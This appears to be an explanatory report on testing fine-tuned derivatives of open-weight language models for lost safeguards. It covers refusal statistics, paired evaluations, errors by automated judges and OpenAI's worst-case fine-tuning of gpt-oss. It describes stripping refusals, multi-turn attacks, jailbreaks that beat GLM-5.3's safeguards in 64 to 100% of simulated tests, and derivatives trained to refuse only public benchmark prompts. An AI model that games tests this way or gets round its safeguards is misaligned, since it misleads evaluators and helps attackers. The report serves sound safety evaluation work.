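Bugaud's results suggest that repeated answers to the same request tend to agree. The confidence intervals became about 1.4 times as wide when the calculation accounted for correlation between the three attempts at each request. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.5, although part of it reflects differences between the five models. Fraser and colleagues studied 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, and one of their main questions was how repeatable safety scores are under random sampling.

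If the user rewords the request, 89% is no longer an upper limit, because the new version may be much more likely to succeed. Attempts within one conversation also affect each other, because the model's earlier replies are part of the input for the next one.

Getting an answer is also easier than getting a correct one. If the model answers 20% of the time and 10% of its answers are correct, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten independent tries is 18%. If half its answers are correct, the chance rises to 65%. The user then has to work out which answer is right, which is fairly easy for a program they can run but hard and dangerous for chemistry instructions.

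### What partial refusals still prevent

Refusals work much better against people who ask directly and give up after one refusal, such as a curious teenager, a bored customer using a shop's chatbot, or an employee who pastes in something without thinking. For this group, a model that refuses 97% of direct requests prevents nearly all of the harmful answers.

Suppose 1,000 people ask a model for harmful help, and the model refuses each attempt independently 80% of the time. If 900 of them try once, 180 get an answer. If the other 100 try ten times each, 89 get one. The refusals stop 731 of the 1,000 people, which is a large benefit, but they stop only 11 of the 100 who persist. How much harm this prevents depends on which group would have done more damage.

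Many people who get a harmful answer lack the skill or motive to use it. Refusals add another obstacle, and the extra effort may deter some people who are only mildly interested. Defenders of partial safeguards call this friction. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar case for the security tools that companies place around open models. It argues that these tools reduce a company's exposure even though they can't stop every misuse.

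A coding derivative's occasional refusals do little to stop a determined user who can switch to an uncensored model that does the same job. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored versions of advanced open-weight models. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that people have fine-tuned many open models specifically for harmful tasks.

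Refusals may be slightly harder to get around when a derivative has a rare skill, because there may not yet be an uncensored version with that skill. The user would then have to remove the refusals without damaging the skill. According to Transformer, further training of this kind takes little expertise or money, so the obstacle is probably small.

Developers are working on safeguards that survive modification, but *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too much on current methods.

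### How much harm open models have done

Overestimating refusals is more dangerous when people can do more damage with the help that open models give. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, has become the main test case. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete cyber exploits on its own and that its lax safeguards significantly increased what malicious actors could do. They added that defenders could benefit from the same abilities.

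Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models and so has a commercial interest in the comparison. But the model's ability is not much in doubt. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to trusted defenders because of its hacking skills.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted that the consequences would be so serious. On 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights, he argued that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, cyberattacks would have increased but not become a different kind of threat.

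A wave of critical software vulnerabilities, which some people called "Black October", then came to light. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he still largely held his view but was nervous about it. He had earlier used "fine" to describe how the world would have coped, and he conceded that the word might understate the disruption to people who had not expected any.

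His strongest argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to put the site where victims would find it. In terms of the formula, the chance of real damage is h multiplied by the chance that the attacker completes all the other steps.

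Saxe (2026) writes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers have not completely changed how they operate, even though tools for deceiving people with AI have been widely available for a few years. Skilled teams could already break into any organisation they wanted, so AI adds less to what they can do. But Saxe also writes that attackers can make open models more useful than closed ones by removing safety training and adding skills, which would raise both r and q.

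A month without a publicly attributed attack is weak evidence of safety, because attackers have no reason to name the model they used and investigators often can't identify it. Bengio and colleagues note that there is still only limited systematic data on how common and severe AI-enabled scams and fraud are. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add beyond that of closed ones.

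Lambert's argument is also about harm, not about what we can learn from refusals. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3's safeguards, its refusals can't be the main reason for the lack of visible attacks. Lambert may then be right that trusting refusals does less harm than many people fear, but that would not make refusals better evidence of how a model behaves.

### Whether people are misled

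A model's remaining refusals can be weak evidence of safety without misleading anyone. A company that knows the evidence is weak can add a filter or run more tests. The refusals do harm when someone relies on them and leaves out a protection they would otherwise have used.

The closest survey is *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, for which Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on existing AI models and surveyed 86 more. One interviewee described a check much like the one at the start of this section, in which the team picks some questions at random and sees whether the model answers safely. A model that refuses ten out of ten random questions could still comply with as many as 26% of such questions, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to the kinds of question in the sample.

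Eight of the 16 said they relied on the companies behind the models to follow safe practices, often because of those companies' reputations. A developer who chose a Llama derivative because of Meta's reputation would be misplacing that trust, since Meta doesn't control how others modify its models.

Other answers suggest that many developers don't take safety for granted. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees described some form of safety testing. In the survey, only 16% gave a low priority to testing for problems in a model's behaviour, such as harmful or unreliable answers, although 27% gave a low priority to testing for misuse. About 85% agreed that safety benchmarks were lacking, and one interviewee complained that no metric could show whether a model was "safe enough". Developers who hold this view are unlikely to treat a few refusals as proof that a model is safe.

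The survey relies on developers' own accounts of their practices, and not all of them worked with language models. Gao and colleagues also did not ask what developers conclude when a model refuses, so the survey can show careless testing but not false confidence.

A later survey, in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), casts some doubt on the importance of reputation. Among people who reuse models, 40.3% named size as critical to their choice and 37.5% named documentation quality, the two most common answers. They named the organisation's reputation and the model's popularity least often. The two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a developer can choose a model for its size and still assume that its maker took care of safety. But documentation is not a dependable alternative, as the model cards in Han and Takahashi's audit showed.

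Research on ordinary users has focused on questions other than whether a refusal makes them overestimate a chatbot's safety. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), for example, studied how different ways of refusing affect people's perceptions of a chatbot.

Records of real incidents don't answer the question either. Gao and colleagues classified 874 entries in a public database of AI failures. Irresponsible or unintended use, including over-reliance on a system's output, contributed to 30.9% of them, and malicious use to 27.7%. But the database covers incidents ranging from self-driving cars to automated layoffs, and the categories don't identify cases in which someone trusted a model because it had refused a request.

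Researchers could test the claim directly by showing developers how a derivative responds to harmful requests in one subject, asking them to estimate its compliance rate in another, and comparing their estimates with the measured rate. They could also ask whether the developers would still add a filter, to learn whether any false confidence affects their decisions.

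## How should a published derivative be tested?

A handful of refusals is weak evidence that a derivative kept its safeguards. The best method is a paired evaluation, in which the tester sends the same requests to the derivative and its base model and compares the answers. A small developer can afford one, but a small test can easily miss a doubling of harmful compliance, and the automated judges that usually score the answers can make errors larger than the change being measured.

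No official guide covers all the testing a published derivative needs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, covers capability tests but not refusal tests. A draft guide announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* covers automated benchmarks in general. Much of the advice on running a test also applies to refusal tests.

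### A paired evaluation, step by step

1. Identify the base model. If the derivative comes from a raw model, the tester should run both the raw parent and the safety-trained version.
2. Write down the plan before running anything, including which results would stop a release. Otherwise it is tempting to report only the benchmarks that came out well.
3. Fix the prompts and settings. Both models get the same requests, standing instruction, length limit and temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. The exception is the chat template, the hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Each model needs the template it was trained with.
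4. Run a small batch and read the answers. The International Network advises comparing early results with published scores, because a wrong template or heavy quantization can degrade a model in ways that an average hides.
5. Run the full test on both models and keep every answer, along with the exact versions of the models, judge and software.
6. Score both sets of answers with the same judge, without revealing which model wrote which answer.
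7. Report four changes separately: compliance with harmful requests, over-refusal, general ability and the added skill.

Han and Takahashi followed much of this procedure in their audit but did not test the added skills. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called SafeTune that also keeps over-refusal out of its safety score, so a model can't look safer by refusing harmless requests.

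Tests should run the derivative with the settings people will use. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing every setting a user can change, but that is impossible for a model that anyone can run on their own computer. A reasonable compromise is to test the default settings and one high temperature, each with and without a standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests.

### Harmful requests in the new skill's field

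A broad collection of harmful requests may contain only a few about the derivative's speciality, so the overall compliance rate can make a large change in that field look small. Suppose a base model answers 13 of 313 harmful requests and its coding derivative answers 25, a rise from about 4% to 8%. If the collection has 20 requests about hacking and all 12 extra answers fall there, compliance in that field could have risen from 1 in 20 to 13 in 20. Similarly, Gemma 3's average compliance of 44% in Bugaud's study did not show the gap between trafficking and surveillance.

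The field a derivative was newly trained on needs its own test set because users will ask about it most and the derivative's answers there have probably become more accurate. The broad test set is still necessary, since training on one subject can weaken refusals in others, as it did in CyberLLMInstruct.

Some fields already have suitable tests. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes MedSafetyBench, which follows the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, and CARES, which adds disguised and ambiguous medical requests. TRIDENT and GuardSet-X have sections on law and finance. Developers in other fields will probably have to write their own harmful test requests. They should also write harmless ones on the same topics, such as a nurse's question about the maximum safe dose of a drug, to check whether the derivative can still distinguish them from harmful ones.

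### Willingness and capability

Compliance rates measure how often a model tries to help with harmful requests, but the harm also depends on whether its answers work. Each answer therefore needs one score for whether the model tried to help and another for whether the help would succeed. A tester can check code by running it in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage. An expert has to judge answers about medicine or chemistry.

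Fraser and colleagues show how far the two scores can diverge. They used a Google moderation tool to rate the toxicity of their models' answers to hate-speech requests, excluding refusals, from 0 to 1. The judge counted two models as complying with a request for insults to use against a relative. A fine-tuned Llama model produced a mild remark about the economy, which scored 0.04, while a fine-tuned Mistral model produced a list of crude insults, which scored 0.90.

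Testers still need to measure the added skill on harmless tasks. This shows what buyers gain, and a large improvement in a skill such as finding software flaws is a reason to examine the harmful answers more closely.

### How much safety scores move by chance

Fraser and colleagues wanted to study how to repair fine-tuned models but first had to check whether they could measure safety reliably. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each dataset and leaving out anything about safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 versions. Another 50 came from training Llama on its own answers.

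The tests of these models used SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, and a fine-tuned Mistral model judged the answers. The table shows the results of changing one thing at a time.

| What changed | Effect on compliance with unsafe requests |
|---|---|
| Repeating the test on the same model | Scores varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals |
| Random seed in training | In the most extreme case, 73% with one seed and 82% with another |
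| Temperature raised from 0 to 0.7 | Llama's average rose in every case, with no clear effect on Mistral |
| More passes through the data | Compliance rose or stayed at the raised level |

The temperature effect was so small that a researcher who trained only one Llama model could have found the opposite. In a smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned versions also had widely varying scores, but on average they were safer than the original, probably because OpenAI adds its own protections.

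The seed result shows that a study that trains each model only once can mistake chance variation for an effect of the data. With five draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about 2.3 standard deviations apart, so a gap of nine points suggests a standard deviation of just under four. The difference between two models, each trained once, then has a standard deviation of about 5.5 points (√2 times as much). A researcher comparing two datasets this way would need a difference of about 11 points to be reasonably confident that the data caused it. Training five models on each dataset would reduce this to about five points. These figures come from the widest gap that Fraser and colleagues reported, so the usual uncertainty is probably smaller.

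A published derivative is easier to test because its weights are fixed, so the training seed no longer adds uncertainty. But the results don't apply to the next version, even if the developer retrains it with the same data and settings.

As with Llama, it is unclear whether Fraser and colleagues started from a raw Mistral model. This uncertainty weakens their evidence about how much fine-tuning reduces safety, but not their evidence that safety scores are noisy.

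### What 313 prompts can show

StrongREJECT, the collection that Yong and Bach used, has 313 requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for the uncertainty in such a test. If a model answers a share p of n requests, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

and the standard error of the difference between two models is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n)

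For a rise from 4% to 8% with 313 requests, the standard error is about 1.9 percentage points. The rise is about 2.1 standard errors, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points, so the true change could be negligible or close to a tripling of the original rate.

The test would also often miss a real change of this size. If the true rates were 4% and 8%, only about 56% of such tests would find a statistically significant rise. A tester would need about 550 requests to detect such a rise 80% of the time.

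A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty about a model's true compliance rate. If that rate is p, the chance of no harmful answers to 313 harmful requests is (1 − p)³¹³, which equals 5% when p is about 0.95%. A model with a perfect score could therefore still answer about 950 of every 100,000 harmful requests.

These calculations treat the test requests as a random sample of what users will ask. NIST distinguishes between accuracy on a fixed benchmark and accuracy on similar questions that the benchmark doesn't contain. A buyer cares about the second, and no formula can correct for a test set that leaves out the kind of request the buyer's customers will make.

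### How pairing helps

The formula for the difference ignores a useful fact: both models received the same requests. If they tend to comply with the same ones, much of the uncertainty cancels out. Let b be the share of requests that only the derivative answers and c the share that only the base model answers. The rise is b − c, and its standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

The table shows three ways in which compliance could rise from 4% to 8% on 313 requests.

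| Answered only by the derivative | Answered only by the base model | Standard error | Size of the rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 3.7% | 1.9 points | 2.1 |
| 6% | 2% | 1.6 points | 2.5 |
| 4% | 0% | 1.1 points | 3.6 |

In the top row, the models' answers are unrelated, so pairing doesn't help. In the bottom row, the derivative answers every request its base model answered and some others, which makes the same four-point rise quite convincing. Pairing should usually help, because a derivative often resembles its base model. Testers can only do this calculation if they keep the result for each request, and outsiders can only check it if the testers publish those results.

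Testing several categories creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. With 11 independent categories and a 5% false-alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 43%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies standard corrections for this to every comparison, including those a tester might prefer not to report.

### How repeated runs help

Suppose a tester asks each of n requests K times. Miller shows that the variance of the average is

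(V + W/K)/n

where V measures how much the chance of an answer differs between requests, and W measures the randomness of repeated answers to the same request. Repeating reduces only the W part. For a fixed budget of N answers in total, the formula becomes (KV + W)/N, which is smallest when K is 1. New requests are therefore a better use of the budget than repeats until the tester runs out of good ones.

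Repeating each question can still help a lot when the test set is small. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models, mostly on tests such as mathematics and coding, and found that randomness in answers to the same question usually mattered more than differences between questions. On a coding test with 164 questions, comparing models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between two and four. Refusal tests may benefit less, because models refuse many harmful requests every time.

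Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how consistently models refuse harmful requests. He sent 876 requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received different verdicts on different tries.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at temperature 0 matched the majority verdict for 98.7% of requests. At temperature 1, the match was 90.3% with one answer and 94.8% with three. These figures are slightly too high because the majority includes the answers being checked. The overall compliance rate can be accurate even when some verdicts on individual requests are wrong, if the errors balance out.

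Repeating each request is most useful for finding out what a persistent user could get. Among the requests that a model answered at least once, the median expected number of tries before a harmful answer was two. A test with one answer per request would have recorded some of these requests as refusals.

Lowering the temperature is a bad way to make results more consistent. A model that complies with a request on 40% of tries at a normal temperature may refuse it every time at temperature 0, and the tester would record it as safe. Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. In Larsen's test, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same answer all five times for only 17.6% of requests, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware.

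### Errors by automated judges

Testing with more requests and more runs does not correct a faulty judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four widely used safety judges on 100 answers that people had labelled, half of them harmful. The judges missed between 2% and 50% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the safe ones.

Errors of this size can bury the change a tester is looking for. If H is the true compliance rate, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses and f the share of safe answers that it flags, the measured rate is

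H(1 − m) + (1 − H)f

The judge that comes with HarmBench missed 12% of compliant responses (m) and wrongly counted 22% of the others as compliant (f). With those error rates, a base model that truly complies with 4% of requests would score 24.6%, and a derivative that complies with 8% would score 27.3%. The true rise of 4 points would appear as 2.6 points, which is less than one standard error in an unpaired test with 313 requests.

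Pairing doesn't fix this if the two models write differently. When Eiras and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers as stories without changing their content, the HarmBench judge missed 36% of the harmful ones and flagged 14% of the safe ones as harmful. If fine-tuning had given the derivative this narrative style, its measured rate would be 18%, and it would look safer than its base model despite being twice as likely to comply. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, so this is a serious problem for tests of derivatives. In practice the distortion is probably smaller, because most answers in an ordinary test are plain refusals, which should be easier to judge than the rewritten answers.

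Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the model. Larsen had two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 answers. They agreed on 89.1% of the answers, but Llama labelled 5.6% as compliance and Claude labelled 8.3%. Qwen 2.5 answered 154 requests with the same text five times, and for nine of those requests Claude also gave the identical answers different labels.

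*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports even worse results, with four automated judges doing little better than chance on more than 6,000 answers labelled by people. Their accuracy varied with the model and the subject. Agreement among the judges did not reliably show that they were right, so a panel of judges cannot replace human checks. But the sample included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals. The result therefore applies to doubtful cases and does not mean that half of all verdicts in an ordinary test are wrong.

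Specialised derivatives are harder to test because automated judges are particularly likely to disagree with experts in scientific and safety-critical fields, according to the research organisation RAND. Clinicians therefore need to check at least some of a medical derivative's answers.

For a small test, the simplest remedy is to read every answer. Two models and 313 requests produce 626 answers, which one person could read in about ten and a half hours at a minute each. A tester with less time should read every flagged answer and a random sample of the others. Even if a sample of 100 unflagged answers contains no mistakes, the judge could still be missing harm in up to 3% of all unflagged answers, enough to hide much of a four-point rise.

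### Conversations, tools and languages

Single-question tests miss models that give in gradually. In the Japanese medical test by Liu and colleagues, two II-Medical derivatives scored below 4 out of 10 by the third turn. The seven strategies for leading a model towards a harmful answer produced similar scores, so a small developer can probably use only one or two. For a paired test, the tester should write all the user's messages in advance so that neither model faces a more skilful questioner. The conversations will still diverge because each model also responds to its own earlier replies.

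A derivative that can run code or send messages needs a test of what it does as well as what it writes. It might write a warning and carry out the harmful command anyway, or agree to help and then fail. Han and Takahashi included 500 requests to misuse a code interpreter, and language models judged the replies. A fuller test would give the derivative and the original model the same tools in a sandbox with fake accounts and record their actions.

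Fraser and colleagues tested only in English. Safety can differ between languages, as it did in the Japanese medical test, so a result in one language is not enough for a model that people will use in another. Translation is an easy way to extend a test, but translated requests add less information than the same number of new ones. In a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages, Miller found that the standard error was almost twice as large once he accounted for the similarity between translations. Similarly, 313 requests in five languages produce 1,565 answers but may provide little more information than the original 313.

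### Public test questions

Anyone can download HarmBench, AdvBench and most other collections of harmful requests. If a modifier's training data includes these requests with refusals as the answers, the derivative may refuse them but still comply with harmful requests it wasn't trained on. This is called contamination. Pairing the derivative with its base model cancels some of the contamination if the base model was trained on the same requests, but not the part that the modifier added.

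A tester can check for contamination by writing new requests on the same subjects as the public ones and running them through both the derivative and its base model. If the derivative does better than the base model on the public requests but worse on the new ones, contamination is a likely cause. The new requests have to stay private to remain useful, and they should sound like real users, since models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. NIST has a programme that similarly tests models on data their developers can't see, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

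### Two proposed test sets

The table proposes a minimum test for a small developer and a fuller test for a derivative with a dangerous skill, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Every test applies to both models.

| Part of the test | Small developer | Derivative with a dangerous skill | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad harmful requests | 300, one answer each | 1,000, three answers each | Evidence that losses can spread beyond the new field |
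| Harmful requests in the new field | 200, three answers each | 500, ten answers each, at least half of them private | Evidence that averages hide differences between subjects |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | 200, half from the new field | 500, half from the new field | Evidence that some derivatives refuse far more than their base models |
| General ability and added skill | One standard test of each | The same, plus realistic tasks | Evidence that general ability often falls |
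| Quality of harmful answers | A note on whether each flagged answer looks usable | Experts or working tests check every flagged answer | Evidence that compliance and harm differ, but judgement about how to grade |
| Conversations | 30 scripted, with three turns | 200 scripted, plus several days of attempts by experts | Evidence that refusals weaken in later turns, but judgement about the numbers |
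| Tools | Only if the derivative will have them | Harmful tasks in a sandbox | Mostly judgement |
| Languages | The main language of its users | Every language it is advertised for | Some evidence that results differ, but judgement about coverage |
| Human checks | Every flagged answer and 100 others per model | Two people who don't know which model wrote the answers | Evidence of judge errors, but judgement about the amount of checking |

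The number of requests balances cost against precision. With 200 requests in the new field, a tester would detect a rise in compliance from 5% to 15% about nine times in ten, even without pairing, but would usually miss a rise from 4% to 8%. If a model complied with none of the 1,000 broad requests in the fuller test, its true compliance rate could still be about 0.3%.

Deciding how large a rise should stop a release is a matter of judgement. A four-point rise may be tolerable in a derivative that drafts contracts but unacceptable in one that can write working exploits. The developer should set the limit before seeing the results, because after weeks of training it is easy to find reasons to accept any result.

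## Can the original developer test for what others will build?

Each derivative needs its own paired evaluation, and Hugging Face gains about 200 new Qwen derivatives a day. The original developer could instead run one test before release, by training its own model to be as dangerous as possible. If that version stays below a danger threshold, it matters much less how many refusals remain after others modify the model. OpenAI ran such a test, called worst-case fine-tuning, on its gpt-oss models in 2025. The result was a useful but temporary limit on how dangerous the models could become, and it covered only the fields OpenAI tested and the methods available at the time.

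### The logic of the limit

Let D(m) be a model's score on a test of dangerous ability after a modification m. Let T be the set of all modifications that someone with a given budget, data and skill could make. The developer wants to know whether

max D(m) < τ, taken over every m in T

where τ is the score at which it would refuse to release the model. If the inequality holds, every derivative that people make with those means is below τ, whatever they intended. The developer doesn't need to know how many refusals survive, because the worst-case version has practically none.

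A developer can't try everything in T, so it does a few training runs and takes the highest score, which may be lower than the true maximum. A high score proves that a dangerous derivative is possible, but a low score may only mean that the developer didn't find the right training. The argument also assumes that nobody with the same means can train the model better than its developer can, which is plausible for a leading company on the day of release.

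The resources for further training a model keep growing after its release, while the published weights stay the same. A government or a large company may spend more than the developer assumed. New training methods and stronger models to learn from also appear. The Gemini model whose reasoning Muennighoff and colleagues used to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct came out after Qwen2.5, so Alibaba could not have included that data in a test before release. New training data on hacking or biology could also become available only after a model's release.

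### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI published in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version of the model not to refuse requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They gave other versions further training in biology or hacking.

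OpenAI's threshold was a level it calls High. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, and also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

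| Test | Worst-case gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | Level with all three, within the margin of error |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
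| Four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About level on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional hacking competitions | Worse | No comparison |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | Both at 0% without hints | No comparison |

A refusal test can reveal little about the worst case. On questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the worst-case version beat the approximate score of human experts. That version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had written training data for that task.

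Further training barely improved the model's hacking. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals did not help. Most of the model's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. Repeated attempts would help an attacker more than further training. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would solve 75% of the professional challenges with 367 attempts at each. Someone searching open-source code in private may be able to make that many attempts, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

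According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level.

This is fairly strong evidence about the derivatives that most people could have made in 2025, because few modifiers have training methods as good as OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence about the best-equipped attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets, gave the model only basic tools and did not try further training on large amounts of biology text. They also didn't train the other open models to be dangerous, so those models' true limits are probably higher than the table shows,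 which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance over them than it was.

OpenAI's conclusion also covers only biology and hacking, so a derivative of gpt-oss could become very good at fraud or stalking without contradicting it.

### How the comparison has aged

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models were still well below expert hackers and struggled to carry out complex attacks from start to finish. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released a year later, shows how quickly that changed. In Anthropic's September 2026 tests, it produced 50 browser exploits in 410 attempts (12.2%), and Claude Mythos Preview produced 56 (13.7%). The standard error of the difference is at least 2.3 percentage points, so the test can't distinguish the two models.

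Other testers also found strong hacking skills:

- **Multi-stage attacks.** The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). It was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.
- **Progress since the previous version.** Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).
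- **Attacks on unpatched software.** Epoch AI's Firefox attack exploited a delay, because Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to the flaws behind them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six Firefox releases.

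GLM-5.3 had not caught up with the newest closed models. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws.

The way GLM-5.3 acquired these skills casts doubt on a limit set in 2025. Zhipu attributes them to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. A well-funded modifier can apply the same kind of training to any downloaded weights. OpenAI's hacking training added little to gpt-oss in 2025, but only repeating the test with current methods would show whether that is still true.

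Stronger open models have probably also reduced the added risk from derivatives of gpt-oss, even though the estimate of those derivatives' maximum ability is out of date. An attacker who can download GLM-5.3 has little reason to spend millions of dollars improving a weaker model.

Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in judging each release by how much danger it adds beyond existing models. If every developer may publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last one, open models can become very dangerous without any single release looking like a large step. A developer therefore needs a fixed threshold as well as a comparison with other models.

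A worst-case test of GLM-5.3 could only have shown more danger, because the model was already dangerous as released. Axios reports that Zhipu delayed the weights by two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques still got past those safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

### The safety gap and model size

Worst-case fine-tuning estimates how dangerous a model could become. The safety gap measures how much of the danger already in a model its safeguards are holding back. Dombrowski and colleagues built their Safety Gap Toolkit to compare a released model with versions of it that have no refusals. Like the earlier formula for harmful help, their measure is a product:

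effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

and the safety gap is this figure for the model without refusals minus the figure for the released model.

The toolkit measures the compliance rate on 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It measures accuracy on nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related knowledge, which are harmless in themselves. To stop refusals from lowering the accuracy score, it scores the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, even if the model would have written a refusal.

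Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama-3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. The gap grew with model size. This can happen even if large and small models refuse equally well, as an example with invented numbers shows.

| Model | Compliance, released → without refusals | Accuracy | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% → 90% | 30% | 24 points |
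| Large | 10% → 90% | 75% | 60 points |

Removing the same refusals from both models exposes more knowledge in the larger one. If a developer releases a larger model with the same refusal rate as its previous one, users of the weights can therefore get more information from it by removing the refusals.

The size of the gap is less informative than its trend. Since guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, a model with no relevant knowledge could still have a gap of almost 25 points. Multiplying two separate averages also gives only a rough estimate of how often a model gives working help. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic harmful requests with answers checked by experts, but they knew of no such collection and thought publishing one could be dangerous.

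The safety gap can also understate what a derivative could do, because the comparison versions lose refusals without gaining skills. If a modifier also raised the large model's accuracy from 75% to 85%, its effective dangerous capability would rise from 67.5% to 76.5%. The gap is best treated as a minimum for what others could build, and developers can use worst-case fine-tuning to look for the maximum.

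A developer can also use the toolkit before release to test whether training on sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless examples accidentally erodes a model's safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published and found no sign that any of them had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

### When the safeguard is missing knowledge

A developer can also try to make a model safer by keeping dangerous material out of its training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge to share if it stops refusing. But anyone who later trains the model on the missing material removes this safeguard, and they may have good reasons for that training. For example, a company might train the model on virology papers to help vaccine researchers. The derivative could then give more dangerous help than its base model, even if it refused just as often.

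The best evidence that such a safeguard can last comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025). O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of their training data, then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, and the filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a derivative with a search tool might find what the filter had kept out of its weights.

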